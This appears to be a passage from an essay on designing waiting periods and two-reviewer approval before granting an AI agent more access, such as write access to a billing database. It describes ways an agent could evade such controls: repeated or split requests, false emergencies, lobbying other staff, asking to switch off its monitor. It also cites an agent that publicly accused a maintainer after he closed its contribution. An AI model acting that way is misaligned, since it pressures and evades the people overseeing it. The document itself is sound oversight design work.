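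This comparison pools the three designs, so it does not show the effect of the 30-second wait alone. The experiment also predates today's AI agents, and choosing a substitute for rice is very different from granting access to a database.

These participants also waited before they saw the advice, so they had a chance to form their own view. A reviewer under a waiting rule has usually read the agent's request already and spends the wait with the agent's account in mind. The company could follow the experiment more closely by first showing the reviewer only the access the agent is requesting and the records it would change, and showing the agent's explanation later.

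Later guidance supports this order. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes radiology workflows in which doctors make their own judgement before they see the AI system's. This can reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The EDPS also recommends giving people enough time to review decisions, though it does not set a minimum wait. It cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse.

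Buçinca and colleagues found two drawbacks that would probably also apply to a waiting rule. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so reviewers may look for ways around an effective wait. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A wait gives reviewers time to examine a request, but some will spend the 24 hours on other work and then approve the request after only a glance.

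### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The AI developer Anthropic has recently adopted a wait for a different purpose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that for 14 days after training, the company will hold back each new model that "advances the frontier" and will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the experiment on 30 November 2026.

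Anthropic did not design this wait to protect anyone from pressure. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes such speed limits among five principles for legislation. He also suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

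The 14-day wait does share the main advantage of a waiting rule. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a certain kind of model, however strong the case for using that model. But the announced wording only forbids the use for 14 days and doesn't require anyone to approve it afterward, so the restriction ends by default. Under the same design, write access to a database would be allowed after the wait even if nobody had approved it.

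Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. If six more generations of models led to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would postpone that point by only 84 days. The criticism concerns a far greater danger than a billing error, but it applies to any wait in which nobody examines the decision, because such a wait only delays the bad result.

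### What a persistent agent could still do

A waiting rule delays the answer to each request but doesn't limit how many requests an agent can make. If the agent may submit a new request every day, even a small chance of approval each time adds up, so the waiting rule needs to be paired with one that makes refusals last.

The agent could also try another reviewer or approach people who have influence over the first one. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to contact the reviewer might still tell the sales team that their customers' invoices are late because one person has refused access, and the sales team would then ask the reviewer to grant it.

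An AI agent can respond to a refusal without repeating its request, as one did in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), the agent had submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission, the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice. In an account quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that closing the submission was routine, because the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code.

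It is hard to know how much a person directed the agent, and Mossdorf, in *WTF*, writes only that the bot had "apparently" published the post. Regardless, a ban on contacting the maintainer would have covered the reply but not necessarily the post. A no-contact period for AI agents should therefore also forbid them to discuss the reviewer or the pending decision with other people, except through a channel the company monitors.

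An agent could also avoid a wait by splitting its request. The billing agent could ask 340 times to correct a single record, and each request would look routine. To prevent this, software can add up everything an agent has obtained during a task and start the wait once the total passes a limit. The limit has to reflect the possible harm, since one change to the tax rate could affect more invoices than 340 corrected addresses.

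An agent could also claim an emergency to avoid the wait. If emergency requests led to the same access as ordinary ones, an agent that wanted access would have a reason to call every request an emergency. The company would then have to judge each claim under time pressure, which the wait was supposed to prevent. An emergency route is safer if it grants less access than the ordinary route, because an agent then gains little from a false claim.

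Finally, the agent could make a case that still convinces the reviewer the next day. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a day would remove little of an AI system's influence. Ashraf cites a study of romance scams in which, after a week of conversation, people complied with an AI agent's request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for human operators. A waiting period that began with the request would have come after most of the persuasion.

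### The long campaign against XZ Utils

Pressure can last far longer than any wait a company would tolerate. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many versions of Linux depend on. Lasse Collin maintained it alone in his own time for years, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. He was often slow to deal with changes other people submitted.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in late 2021. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). By May 2022 Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes. On 19 May an account under the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of XZ was still maintained. Collin apologised for his slowness, wrote that his resources were "too limited", and said Tan might have a bigger role in future.

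Eight days later an account named Jigar Kumar complained that a change had been waiting for over a month. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. LWN reports that many people now think the accounts that criticised Collin were sock puppets, false identities created to make him accept another maintainer. The security site Securelist describes Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities that pressed him to hand over the project.

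Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without Collin's approval, although The Intercept (2024) notes that the exact timing is unclear. Tan used this access to hide a backdoor in XZ that let the attacker run commands remotely on affected systems without logging in. According to Cox, the operation took more than two years.

A 24-hour wait would hardly have interrupted this campaign, because the three messages came 8 and 11 days apart. Even if each refusal had blocked new attempts for 30 days, the attacker could have tried again about two dozen times in two years. A limit on messages from each sender would also have failed, because the messages came under different names.

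More time to think might even have helped the attacker. Collin was short of time and Tan had supplied useful changes, so the argument for sharing the work was sound as far as Collin could tell. The problem was Tan's identity and intentions, which Collin could not have discovered by thinking longer.

A limit on what one maintainer could do alone might have helped more. Tan could have shared the routine work while a second person had to approve each change before release. But this would have required a second trustworthy person, and the attacker exploited the project's shortage of people. An employer with several reviewers could require a second approval, an option Collin lacked.

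A common proposal for AI agents, recommended by Bengio and colleagues, is to relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate that they are reliable. That makes sense when an agent continues to do the same kind of work, but in the XZ affair, Tan had also built up a record of useful contributions. A good record with small permissions is weaker evidence about what an agent will do with much larger ones, so a large new grant should require the waiting period whatever the agent's history.

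The available accounts describe false human identities, so the case shows how long pressure can last but isn't evidence of how AI agents behave. People had to keep up that campaign for more than two years, whereas an AI agent could send messages for as long as someone ran it, and copies of it could approach hundreds of maintainers at once.

### Where a company can afford to wait

Bengio and colleagues think people cannot approve every action in a long and complex task. A wait before each approval would be even less practical. If an agent needed 200 approvals in sequence and each took a day, a task that might otherwise take an afternoon would take more than six months. People would soon turn the rule off, as many users of coding agents have already done with permission prompts.

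A simple calculation shows where a wait could pay for itself. Let *b* be the share of requests that a reviewer should refuse, *e*₀ the chance of wrongly approving such a request without a wait, *e*₁ the chance with a wait, and *H* the harm from a wrongful approval. If *D* is the average cost of the delay for each request, including any harm from postponing good repairs, the wait is worthwhile when

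*b* × (*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H* > *D*.

Suppose one request in 100 is bad, and waiting cuts the chance of wrongly approving it from 10% to 5%. If a wrongful approval would cost £1 million, the wait saves an average of £500 per request. A company that grants such access once a month could probably accept a day's delay for that saving. If a wrongful approval would cost only £200, the wait saves an average of 10 pence, and almost any delay would cost more than that.

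These figures are invented. The most uncertain quantity is the improvement from *e*₀ to *e*₁, which depends largely on whether the reviewer uses the day to check the agent's claims.

A wait makes most sense for rare grants of power that are hard to take back, such as passwords, write access to live records, permission to spend money or the right to approve other agents' requests. It also makes sense before deleting backups, because people rely on those to reverse other mistakes.

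Stop orders must take effect at once, because a wait would leave the customers' records at risk. Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any time, using controls the agent cannot tamper with.

The wait should therefore apply only to decisions that give an agent more power or let it continue after a stop. A reviewer's decision to withdraw access should take effect immediately, but a decision to restore it should wait. The company should classify each order by its effect, because an agent might describe a request for more freedom as a request to stop something. For instance, a request to stop the software that monitors the agent should wait, because granting it would give the agent more freedom.

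Stopping an agent can also cause damage, for example by leaving half the records in an old format and half in a new one. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's "containment ladder", which first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down permanently. A reviewer could pause the billing agent at once and decide later whether to end the task.

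### A sample rule for the billing database

The following rule illustrates how these parts could fit together. It is untested, and the periods are examples.

1. A request for write access waits 24 hours. The agent may not contact the reviewers or discuss the request with other staff during that time.
2. Two reviewers then decide separately. The second reviewer sees only the written case.
3. The agent gets access only if both approve within two working days. Silence counts as refusal.
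4. A refusal stands for 30 days and covers every request with the same aim, unless the facts change.
5. In an emergency, one reviewer may immediately approve steps that the company can reverse.

Suppose the agent submits its request at half past two on a Tuesday, with the invoices due to go out at six. The first reviewer uses the emergency route to put the 340 affected invoices on hold, and the rest go out on time. The reviewer also lets the agent prepare its corrections in a copy of the database. Neither step commits the company to the repair, because it can release the invoices or discard the copy at any time. But 340 customers will still receive their invoices late.

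The first reviewer now has until Wednesday afternoon to test some of the corrections against the logs and ask a colleague whether there is a safer repair. The ban on contact keeps the agent from adding arguments in the meantime. If the first reviewer has a factual question, the answer should go into the written case, where both reviewers can see it.

The second reviewer has not seen the agent's earlier messages, spoken to the first reviewer or had to refuse anything that afternoon. The written case sets out which records the agent would change, how long it needs access, how the company could undo the changes and what would happen if the company refused the request. Separate software should attach each record's old and new values, so the second reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

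If a reviewer falls ill, the request lapses and the invoices stay on hold, because the rule treats silence as refusal. The company can reduce these delays by naming substitutes in advance. The agent should have no part in choosing them. Otherwise it could time its requests for days when the stricter reviewer was away.

Thirty days is a long time to wait if the reviewers refused only because the request was too broad. As under the cap on requests proposed earlier, the reviewers could invite a narrower request, which would start a new 24-hour wait. A new fact would count only if someone else could confirm it and it affected the reason for refusal. For example, if the reviewers had refused because there was no recent backup, a completed backup would count, but a better-written explanation of the same repair would not.

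The emergency route depends on whether the company can reverse the step. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which Bengio and colleagues describe as bundles of agent actions that people can reverse as a unit. These work for changes within the company's own systems, but they can't take back an invoice that has been sent or a password that an outsider has seen. The company should therefore list the permitted emergency steps beforehand and not rely on the agent's assurance that a step is safe.

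### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose that each reviewer has a 5% chance of approving a request that they should refuse. If two reviewers decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With one such request a month, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in a year is about 3% with two reviewers and about 46% with one.

The low figure depends on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If both misread the database for the same reason, the second review adds little. Suppose that a share *s* of bad requests would fool anyone, and that the reviewers err independently on the rest with probability *q*. The chance that both approve a bad request is then

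*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*².

In the table below, *q* varies so that each reviewer alone still has a 5% chance of error.

| Share of bad requests that would fool anyone | Both approve a given bad request | At least one approval in 12 monthly requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 3% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% |

If just 2% of bad requests would fool every reviewer, each request is about eight times as risky as it would be with fully independent reviewers. At 5%, the second reviewer adds no protection.

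Two reviewers are likely to make the same errors when both rely on advice from the same AI system. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Choosing a more senior second reviewer would therefore not be enough to make the two reviewers' errors independent.

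A clear written case can also mislead both reviewers. In another study that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments using a machine's recommendations. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. The billing agent writes one case for two readers, so the most useful argument for it is one that would convince almost anyone. If it learns which arguments succeed, the share of bad requests that fool both reviewers could rise.

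Reviewers with the same employer may also share a motive. The EDPS reports a study of 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness when they worked with an AI system's recommendations. If both reviewers at the billing company know that managers want the invoices sent, both may lean towards approval, even if they never speak to each other.

The company can make the reviews more independent, though not completely. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second confirms or challenges the first's decision, and reviewers who work in parallel without knowing each other's answers. Parallel review suits the sample rule better because one reviewer's approval cannot influence the other. The company could also give the reviewers different tasks. One might check the agent's account against the logs while the other looks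 for a way to make the repair without write access.

The 5% error rate is an assumption. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and two independent reviewers who erred that often would both approve about 75% of them. Reviewers who see one request a month and have a day to examine it should do better. The company could plant errors to measure how often each reviewer errs and how often both approve the same bad request.
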